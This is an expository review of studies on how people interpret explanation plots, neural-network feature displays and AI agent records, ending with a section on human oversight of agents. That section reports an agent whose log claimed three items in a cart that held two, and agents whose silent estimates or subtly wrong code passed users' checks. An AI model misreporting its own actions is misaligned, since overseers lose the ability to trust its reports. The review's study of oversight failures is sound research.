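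An importance chart ranks inputs but doesn't show why they matter, and readers fill in the reasons themselves. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2023 study of what people infer from explanations, found that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand, even when those explanations were true. Clearer axes might therefore correct the misreadings in the table above without stopping people from inventing reasons.

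### Does seeing the formula help people catch mistakes?

If plots are hard to read, a model simple enough to show in full might seem safer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, with hypotheses recorded in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but its predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the presentation.

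One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for how unusual that combination was. The researchers wanted to know whether people would correct the inflated price.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | How people who saw the formula did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | They corrected the price less |
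| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | They corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Everyone guessed all the prices before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | They corrected it less without the warning, with no detectable difference when they saw it |

The formula helped people predict the two-input model's output, but it did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where most of them would have done better by accepting its predictions.

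Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange layout. They also considered whether people anchored on their own forecasts of the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, people wrote down these forecasts before giving their own price, and those who knew the formula wrote down higher figures for the odd apartment. But the fourth experiment left out this step and the difference in people's own prices remained, so anchoring can't fully explain it. The warning's effect fits the distraction explanation better.

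The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula, which added so much per bathroom that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. Participants had the same information, but they were pricing one apartment after another and had little reason to ask where the formula would fail. These results come from laypeople using a very simple model, but auditors may have the same problem. An auditor who opens a display to understand one prediction may overlook a fault that would be obvious if they were looking for faults.

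### Are people better off without the plots?

The 2020 study couldn't show whether the plots had made things worse, because every participant had them. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a group without plots, in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. That group used an ordinary workflow without interpretability output, two groups had fixed GAM or SHAP plots, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. All five groups explored the data and answered the same questions about it and the model.

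People who relied on the fixed plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without plots, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. The interactive tools took more mental effort and still did not lead people to accurate answers, although the researchers had hoped interaction would make them think more carefully.

The researchers attribute these results to satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and the user has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 seems right, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But this passenger was in first class, so the prediction stays the same. A user with a plot of the age effect has a plausible answer immediately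 and may not test it. The group without plots had to examine the data themselves, which may be why they learned more.

Studies of people using explanations to judge individual cases have produced less alarming but still discouraging results. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, an early study (2019), found no significant difference in performance when 159 participants processed alerts with and without SHAP. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of SHAP's calculation, which differ mainly in how they fill in unknown inputs, with no explanation.

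None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6 for reporting a higher level. The version with the best accuracy estimate had an odds ratio of 1.19, and the reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. The study therefore can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but its results don't justify the increased confidence.

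In contrast, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainable AI improves task performance* that experts performed better when the AI explained its predictions. They reasoned that experts can't easily check an unexplained prediction against what they know about their field. An expert who knows what a real defect or disease looks like can judge the explanation independently. The data scientists looking at the census records had only a general sense of how age affects income, which wasn't precise enough to rule out a spike at 38.

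Understanding a plot can also reduce trust in the model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people explanations of a loan model that had learned to favour men. Most of the participants had little or no experience of machine learning. Among the 438 who saw displays from existing tools, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28), mostly because they were more likely to notice the bias. In follow-up experiments, redesigning a display to make it easier to understand also made people perceive more bias and trust the model less.

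This seems to conflict with the finding that data scientists trust plots too much, probably because the faults were very different. Kaufman and colleagues included sex among the inputs and showed two applicants who differed only in sex and received different decisions. Most people already know that this is a problem, whereas a spike at 38 looks suspicious only to someone who considers how the data might have gone wrong. Better comprehension probably helps most when readers would recognise the fault if they saw it.

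The ranking of displays also depends on the questions. In this study, the questions were about which inputs had pushed a decision one way or the other. People scored highest with charts that gave the answer directly by showing each input's contribution, including SHAP's. They scored much lower with curves that showed how the prediction would change if one input changed.

### Feeling that one understands

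Readers who notice that a plot confuses them can ask for help, so it matters whether their confidence matches their understanding. In the 2020 survey, confidence in understanding the plots was moderately correlated with accuracy (r = 0.49). In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, the correlation was 0.33. More confident participants tended to be more accurate in both studies, but confidence was far from enough to identify who had understood.

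Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, examined the problem more closely with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants didn't need technical training. They used FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a system recommends job vacancies to different groups and combines four measures of fairness into an overall score. The researchers generated the data themselves, with biases related to age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which groups the system treated worst.

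The study tested understanding with nine questions, six of them open-ended so that participants couldn't do well by guessing. The median score was 40 percent before using the dashboard and 43 percent afterwards. How well participants thought they understood was weakly related to their scores (ρ = 0.26) and more closely related to their existing familiarity with fairness measures (ρ = 0.51). That familiarity had no clear relation to the scores. Participants seem to have mistaken recognising the terms for understanding them.

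Opinions about individual parts of the dashboard were unreliable too. Seven participants named a graph of relationships between attributes as the most helpful part. Only two of them used it for the task it was designed for, and two others couldn't interpret it correctly. Five people who said the graph was hard to interpret got full marks on it.

Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Time spent on the task predicted success, but understanding did not. That makes sense because the dashboard displays each group's scores, so users can find the worst-off group without knowing how the software calculated the scores. They would need to know that to judge whether the scores measure the right kind of unfairness. An auditor could likewise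 find the highest bar in a plot without knowing what its height means.

### Does experience help?

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. Those with longer experience were also slightly less confident in the explanations (r = −0.17) and the models (r = −0.27), and gave lower deployment ratings. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and the two correlations correspond to only about 3 and 7 percent of the variation in confidence. But someone with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while someone with four years' experience saw no problems in charts with rearranged names.

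Later studies are less encouraging. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with prior experience still settled for plausible answers. Those who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident, and to find the tools harder to use. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, professional analysts were no more accurate than other participants after adjustment for differences between cases and for other kinds of expertise.

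Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic data with SHAP, then asked them ten questions about the data and the model. The novices averaged 80.9 percent and the experts 74.2 percent, with similar confidence. The gap is less than one question and about the size of its standard error, so it doesn't show that novices read plots better, but it makes a large advantage for these experts unlikely. However, no participant was older than 30, and the researchers classified them as experts or novices mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test.

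Novices examined the SHAP plots thoroughly and let them guide their exploration, which helped them recall details but risked making them too reliant on the plots. Experts started with hypotheses about the data and consulted the plots selectively. They were more critical but also more rigid. A quiz on the plots' contents may therefore reward the novices' thoroughness without testing whether the experts' caution would have caught a fault like the false ages.

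Experts' stronger expectations could also lead them to make the opposite error and reject a good model because its plot looks wrong to them. Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, registered a trial to test this with up to 200 professional developers, who would build models to predict apartment prices in Germany. Half would have SHAP plots. Separately, half would see the real names of the inputs, while the others would see masked names so they couldn't apply their own beliefs about housing. If the plots lead people to force a model to match their expectations, SHAP should reduce the model's accuracy when the names are visible but not when they are hidden.

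## Can people tell what an internal feature does from its display?

A feature inside a neural network has no documented meaning, unlike the scores in a SHAP plot, so researchers test people's understanding of it by asking for predictions. They show someone the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, then ask which of two new inputs activates it more.

Most of these experiments used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which recognise objects in photographs. Researchers usually studied one channel, or "unit", at a time. A channel is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole picture. Some participants saw the photographs that activate the unit most. Others saw synthetic images made by feature visualisation, in which software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The raw results look noisy, so designers add constraints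 that make the images look more natural, but these constraints may also change what the images reveal about the unit.

With two options, someone who only guesses is right half the time. If we assume that people either know an answer or pick at random, we can estimate the share they know, $k$, from their accuracy $a$ and the chance level $c$:

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

By this estimate, someone who gets 80 percent right knows 60 percent of the answers. The estimate is rough because people also use partial clues.

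A correct answer shows that the person saw some resemblance between the display and the right input, but not that they identified the property that activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes and every example in the display shows a dog's face. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car.

### Photographs and synthetic images

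Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on GoogLeNet, an older image-recognition network. They intended the photographs as a simple baseline for judging the synthetic images. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Participants usually saw examples that activate the unit least as well as examples that activate it most, and they learned after each answer whether it was right.

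| What participants saw | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest examples, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest examples, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest example, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

People scored close to chance without any examples, so synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. People who saw photographs also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The photographs had an advantage because the new images in the test were also photographs. The researchers replied that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural inputs.

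Units that researchers hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones. Experts and lay participants also did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although 23 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Participants only had to be familiar with CNNs to count as experts, so the expert group may have included few people who interpret units professionally.

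When the researchers reviewed individual units, they were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image, and they couldn't explain how. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than deliberation. People can apparently match images by a resemblance they can't describe. That is enough to pass the test, but an auditor has to put a hypothesis into words before anyone else can check it.

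### Predicting what happens when part of the image is covered

Supporters of synthetic images claimed, more specifically, that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, but a synthetic image optimised for a unit that responds only to the eyes need not include it.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy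 with the eyes visible.

The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions. Four groups each saw one kind of example: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no examples and was right 60 percent of the time. The four groups with examples scored 66 or 67 percent. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and found the same pattern.

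The fifth group beat chance because the test image contains clues. A person who sees a bird against a blue sky can guess that covering the bird matters more. Examples improved the accuracy of such guesses by only about seven percentage points, and synthetic images had no detectable advantage over photographs. The blurred photographs are the most surprising case, because they showed directly which part mattered. Participants still had to work out what those parts had in common across nine pictures and find the same thing in a new one.

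Many people who can tell which of two photographs activates a unit can't tell which part of a photograph activates it. Similarly, someone reading a feature dashboard may recognise the kind of text that activates a feature without knowing which words to change to stop it activating.

### Newer models and less extreme examples

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to read, as they might be if having more units lets them use a separate one for each concept. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, trained on anywhere from about a million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each of 767 randomly chosen units.

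People answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model the researchers tested with both. They helped more with models trained to resist deliberately misleading images, but photographs still worked better.

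These scores come from an easy version of the test, in which the new images were the most and least activating ones in the collection. The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images. In the mildest version, the strong image came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost all others. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell nearly to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to read in the original test were not reliably easy to read in the repeated tests.

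One could object that the harder test is unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its peak and to something else at lower levels. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong ones, and took this as a sign that the harder images belonged to the same kind of behaviour. But a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee a single meaning, since a unit could respond strongly to eyes and more weakly to wheels without any gap between the two. Whether or not each unit has a single meaning, people who had studied the strongest examples could not predict a unit's behaviour over most of its range.

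Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest sparse autoencoder would cost about $120 million. Cost is one reason language models, rather than people, now do most of the judging.

### Features in language models

Dashboards for language models show passages of text instead of photographs. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the prediction test to text by asking a judge to find the odd one out among five short passages. Four of the passages activate a feature to a similar degree and have the active words highlighted. The fifth doesn't activate it at all, but has random words highlighted so that a lack of highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. Random guessing is right 20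 percent of the time.

Paulo and Belrose judged 56 features of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million weights. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Correcting for guessing makes these results easier to compare with those for images.

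| Study | Task | Chance | Accuracy | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Choose between two photographs, one network | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Choose between two partly covered photographs | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Choose between two photographs, nine networks | 50% | About 80% | About 60% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Find the odd passage among five | 20% | 65% | 56% |

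We can't tell from the table whether text features are harder to read than image units, because the tasks and the judges differ. Paulo and Belrose designed the test and knew the field well, unlike the crowd workers. The odd passage was also usually easy to spot, because it came from texts that activate other features. If four passages are about deception and the fifth is about baking, a judge will pick the baking passage whether the feature detects deception or only fiction about lying.

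In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so much more or less strongly than the others. If a feature means the same thing at every strength, the passages should look alike and judges should do no better than chance. The judge this time, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, picked out a very weak passage among four very strong ones 51 percent of the time, so the strongest passages often had something in common that the weakest lacked. It could not pick out a strong passage among weak ones. This fits the results for images, where studying the strongest examples was poor preparation for weaker ones.

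AI judges can partly stand in for people on the basic task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same 56 features, it ranked them in much the same order as the human judges did (a correlation of 0.85), though it generally scored them lower. The high correlation means the model can pick out the features people find hard to read, but it doesn't show whether people and the model misread a given feature in the same way, which a designer would need to know to fix the display.

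Many users read a feature's label before its examples, or instead of them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) introduces a language model trained to write better labels. In its human evaluation, three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a written explanation and chose which of two texts strongly activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning but didn't activate it at all, so annotators needed to know more than the general topic.

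The same work includes an automated test in which a language model writes ten new sentences from each label. A sentence succeeds if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest example on record. For 300 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5's labels and 58 percent for SAEExplainer's. The threshold is high, so some failed sentences probably activated the feature a little. Still, a reader who trusts even the best of these labels will often be wrong about what activates the feature strongly.

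In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that it is hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work because researchers measure different things under different conditions. They separately assess whether a feature has a meaning people can understand, whether it reflects the model's mechanism, and whether it is useful for changing behaviour. The prediction tests above mostly address the first question.

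### Tools for finding and checking features

Users also have to find a feature before they can interpret it. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the work into three steps. First, the user types a concept, and the software compares it with the machine-written labels to suggest a layer and a set of features. The user then interprets a feature from its examples and the words it promotes. Finally, the user tests the interpretation by entering new text to see whether the feature activates, or by strengthening and weakening the feature to see how the model's output changes.

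The interpretation step includes a plot meant to expose bad labels. It ranks example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match the label. A text that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly suggests that the label is wrong or incomplete. In one demonstration, an expert examining a feature labelled as referring to plants found such a text, in which "plant" meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant", though it is associated with botany.

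In another demonstration, a feature for heroic films was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. A feature for heroes in general should have responded to all three. The expert concluded that this one was specific to characters from entertainment franchises.

These demonstrations show what a careful user can do with the tool, but they don't measure how often users reach the right answer. For the user study, Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had experience in explainability. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" among the tool's roughly 426,000 features (16,384 in each of 26 layers). They then spent another 20 minutes finding and validating a feature for a concept they chose.

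The students rated the tool between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on every question, including whether it helped them understand what features mean. These ratings measure satisfaction, and Li and colleagues report no score for whether the students chose suitable features or interpreted them correctly. The study also had no comparison group using another tool. High ratings are weak evidence that the students understood the features, because people's confidence was only loosely related to their accuracy in the earlier studies of explanation plots.

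The researchers could have measured correctness with little extra work by holding back some texts and asking each student which of them would activate the chosen feature. This would also have shown whether the validation step improves predictions or mainly makes users more confident. One student said it sometimes took several attempts at strengthening a feature to get a meaningful insight. Repeating the attempt until the output fits a hypothesis does not test the hypothesis.

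The evaluation of SAEfarer comes closer to expert use. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, five PhD students researching interpretability or explainability spent 30 minutes with a model that sorts news articles by topic. All five already knew about sparse autoencoders and had first practised on another model, answering questions that tested whether they could read the displays. The published results include only their opinions, with no measure of how accurately they interpreted features.

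Some students couldn't work out a feature's concept because the dashboard showed only a few words around each activation. When users copied a snippet into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because its activation also depended on parts of the article that the snippet left out. Some students blamed the sparse autoencoder, partly because they couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour in their own tests. They may have been right, but a failed test could also mean that the snippet was too short or that they had misunderstood the feature. They couldn't tell from the display which explanation was correct.

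### Interpretability researchers at work

Interviews could at least show how often researchers run into such problems. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (November 2025) describes a study that invites interpretability researchers, and researchers in other fields who use the methods, to talk for 15 to 30 minutes about their projects and difficulties. The team does not appear to have published any results.

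Three of the four investigators have since studied novices. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that almost all evidence about how users read interpretability output concerns methods that don't examine a model's internal mechanism. For attribution graphs, the main evidence is still developers' written accounts of using them.

PatchLens is a website that lets people without a technical background use the logit lens and activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Researchers randomly assigned 61 people without a technical background to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches how language models are built. Both groups then took a quiz on how these models generate text. PatchLens users got 57 percent right and Transformer Explainer users got 67 percent,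 but the difference was too uncertain to show which tool taught more. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

The quiz did not ask anyone to interpret a particular display, so it didn't measure how well people read the logit lens. According to the log of what people typed, 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many of these prompts copied the form of an example in the tutorial and changed the subject, so a tool's examples may influence which hypotheses its users think to test.

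*Neural Transparency* describes another study of non-specialists. Eighty online users worked with a chatbot, and some of them saw a display of its internal activations for various traits. Users misjudged the activations for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The display increased users' trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues also watched 13 philosophy graduate students learn the logit lens in a workshop. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's intermediate layers. The student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting. But the student with the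 pilot prompt didn't know how to use the result to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior", and others had similar trouble designing an experiment that went beyond a single prompt.

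## What do people miss when they watch an AI agent act?

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and leaves a record that grows with every action, whereas a feature dashboard stays the same while someone reads it. A person watching the agent may overlook the action that mattered.

The most detailed study of this problem, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), used information foraging theory to examine how people assessed what they believed was an AI player of the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, acting simultaneously rather than in turns. Each can see only the areas near their own units, so they send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing.

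### Ten pairs and a pretend AI

The participants were 20 students who had played StarCraft but did not study computer science. They worked in pairs so that they would talk as they went. Each pair studied a replay of the same 16-minute game and could move around the map, open lists of units and production, pause, rewind and change the speed. The researchers asked them to write down every "key decision point", meaning an event critical to the outcome, then interviewed them about why they had looked where they did.

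The replay named the players "Human" and "CPU1", and the researchers told the students CPU1 was an AI that still had some flaws. In fact, both players were human professionals at a tournament, because the researchers needed high-quality play and could not find an AI that was good enough. Some available programs relied on strategies that worked only against other programs. The students generally believed the story, and one said of CPU1 that "he must have been programmed to spam".

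The deception gave the pairs a believable task, but the play they watched followed human conventions, and two pairs described it as "standard". A real AI might do things that no experienced player would recognise, so the study can't show how people cope with behaviour that is strange as well as fast. It also didn't measure how well anyone understood CPU1.

### Mostly "what", rarely "why"

The pairs asked each other 202 questions aloud. Of these, 148 (73 percent) were about what was happening or had happened, and only 21 (10 percent) were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the share of "what" questions is the same without them. Half the pairs never asked why. Pairs asked about half of the "why" questions when they saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected.

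These figures are weak evidence that viewers don't care about reasons. Both partners had the same information, and Penney and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have asked questions they thought their partner couldn't answer. The "what" questions could also take a lot of work. One pair moved between buildings seven times to find out whether a player was producing anything new, although they could have checked a menu in two clicks.

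In the interviews, the researchers classified the reasons for 141 navigations. General monitoring, such as watching how a fight was going, accounted for 46 percent. Another 21 percent were checks on something the pair had already seen and thought might have changed. The pairs made about two-thirds of these navigations, then, just to keep up with the game. About a quarter were responses to a new event.

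### Many short paths

In the earlier debugging studies, by contrast, programmers might see only a few interesting links at any point, but some led through long chains of methods. In StarCraft, most answers were a few clicks away, and the hard part was choosing among the many places to click.

Professional players regularly make several hundred actions a minute. If each of these two made 300, the game would contain 9,600 actions. Early on, when the map was nearly empty, four pairs paused for an average of 90 seconds to study individual objects. Later, 50 copies of a unit got much less attention than one had at the start.

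Each new action could give the pair something else to inspect or make what they already knew out of date. A cue in the game might disappear within seconds, whereas code stays where it is while a programmer reads something else. One student realised too late that a player had been building an important structure: "I didn't even notice he was making an ultralisk den". Rewinding would have shown the event again, but a viewer would first have had to know there was something to look for.

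### Ignoring events or going back

The pairs coped with the overload in two main ways. Some followed one line of events and ignored the rest. Others slowed the replay down or rewound it, which took longer and gave them more to remember. The slowest pair rewound repeatedly and sometimes started a second rewind within the first. One student in that pair said, "I can't keep track of all of it!"

The table shows how long each pair took, which the researchers recorded, and two kinds of decision that the pairs marked. The players built eight new bases during the game.

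| Pair | Minutes spent | Rewinds | New bases marked | Fighting decisions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | None recorded | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | None recorded | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 21 | None recorded | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 39 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 61 | Many | 6 | 28 |

Pairs that took longer did not reliably catch more new bases. Pair 3 caught all eight in 55 minutes, but Pairs 1 and 2 each caught seven in 21 minutes. Pair 10 took the longest and marked 28 fighting decisions but only six bases. Nine of Pair 3's 12 rewinds were to find the times that the researchers wanted on the form, not to look for missed events.

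The pairs also disagreed about how many decisions were key, with the longest list about six times as long as the shortest. The paper's totals range from 11 to 65 per pair, but they probably include some decisions more than once, because they add up to 343 and the paper counts only 228 decisions overall. Adding up the four main categories for each pair instead gives a range of 8 to 48, which is about the same ratio.

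### What drew them away

A new base brings in more resources for building a larger army. Eight of the ten pairs marked at least three new bases as key decisions, so they evidently thought bases mattered. Yet seven of those eight left out at least one new base, and together they left out about 13 of a possible 64.

Penney and colleagues traced nine omissions to what they call distractor cues, which attract attention but lead to little useful information. In eight of them, the distraction was units that were fighting or looked as if they might. Pair 7 missed the last new base because they were following groups of soldiers that turned out to be "still just chilling". A crowded screen was only part of the problem, since some pairs missed the base built 90 seconds into the game, when the map had just 13 objects.

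The pairs overlooked scouting even more, though one student had called good scouting "critical". They marked scouting decisions in the first half of the game but almost none after fighting began, about five minutes in, even though the players kept scouting.

A pair may have seen an event that they left off the form. They may have thought the seventh base was less important than the first six, for example, or been too busy to write it down. Some pairs still talked about what CPU1 could see late in the game without marking it as a decision. The remarks about things they "didn't even notice" are better evidence of real misses, but there are few of them.

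### Do experts attend to different things?

A companion study, *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), analysed 16 professional commentators who worked in pairs, explaining ten StarCraft tournament games live to an audience. Of their 1,024 explanations, 595 described what was happening and only 27, about 3 percent, explained why a player had done something.

*Wait, but Why?*, a later study of game commentary, lists three possible reasons for this. The audience may know the game too well to need explanations, the audience may find them too demanding to follow live, or commentators may not be able to work them out fast enough. Time pressure can't be the only reason, because the student pairs could pause and still rarely asked why.

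The commentators kept a list of everything in production on screen almost all the time, left it to look at the armies when a fight seemed likely, and often checked the losses afterwards. Keeping the list open can help a viewer notice a new base even when nothing dramatic draws attention to it, but only three of the ten student pairs did so in the same way. The commentators could see the whole map, but they switched to one player's limited view 36 times, usually to judge what that player's scouts had found.

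In a longer 2021 paper, *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues analysed the professional commentary on the same game the students had watched. Speaking live, without pausing, the two commentators mentioned scouting 18 times, mostly after the fighting had begun, when the students had almost stopped marking it. The comparison with the students is uneven, because a passing remark takes less commitment than declaring a decision critical, and it involves only one pair of commentators. Still, it suggests that experts are better at returning their attention to quiet events such as scouting.

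Fights drew the experts' attention too. In the companion study, commentators opened the list of units 51 times, and signs of combat prompted 30 of those. Experience may tell viewers what to check, but they can watch only one place at a time. Dodge and colleagues report that in one game, a pair had the camera on a fight at one player's base and missed a second fight, in which the other player lost a base.

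### When the player really was an AI

DeepMind later built AlphaStar, an AI that beat two professional StarCraft players 5–0 each. The 2021 paper examines how commentators and one of the players, MaNa, tried to understand it.

They noticed AlphaStar's odd choices easily but had trouble explaining them. Human players often block the entrance to their base with a wall of buildings, but AlphaStar usually didn't. The commentators considered this a mistake, though AlphaStar kept winning. When it did build a wall, MaNa was just as puzzled and complained, "I don't see any tendencies". Penney and colleagues suggest he saw none because "AlphaStar" was a team of five differently configured networks. He may have been looking for one player's habits in the play of several.

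The students never had this problem, because CPU1 played like a human professional. They could use their knowledge of normal play to decide which events deserved attention. With a real AI, viewers who rely on that knowledge may focus on departures from human custom, whether or not they affect the result. An auditor who knows how a person would do a task could make the same mistake when reading an agent's transcript.

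### From replays to transcripts

An agent's transcript is easier to study than a live game in one respect, because the text doesn't change and the reader can stop at any line. It is therefore mainly people watching an agent work who have to catch cues before they disappear. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising agents that operate websites had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They were also more vulnerable to manipulative designs outside the agent's immediate path.

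Having too many places to look does remain a problem with finished records. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a technology company using an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. The participants were running three tasks at once, which probably made problems harder to notice, but many people plan to use agents this way.

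A transcript can also mislead because, unlike a StarCraft replay, which reproduces the players' actions, it often includes the agent's own account of what it did. When one user had an agent order a pizza, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart. The user believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, much like the students' comments about "standard" play. Judging answers this way could be a serious problem in an audit, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make an important mistake in one step. In a third study, a redesigned display made people faster and more confident but barely more accurate.

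Conspicuous events also affect how people check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified the mistakes that made an automatic check fail. When the code was wrong but passed the check, they fixed only 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

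They checked the code further in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, from a test or question aimed at the task's requirements. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

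A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure (40 percent) than before one (39 percent).

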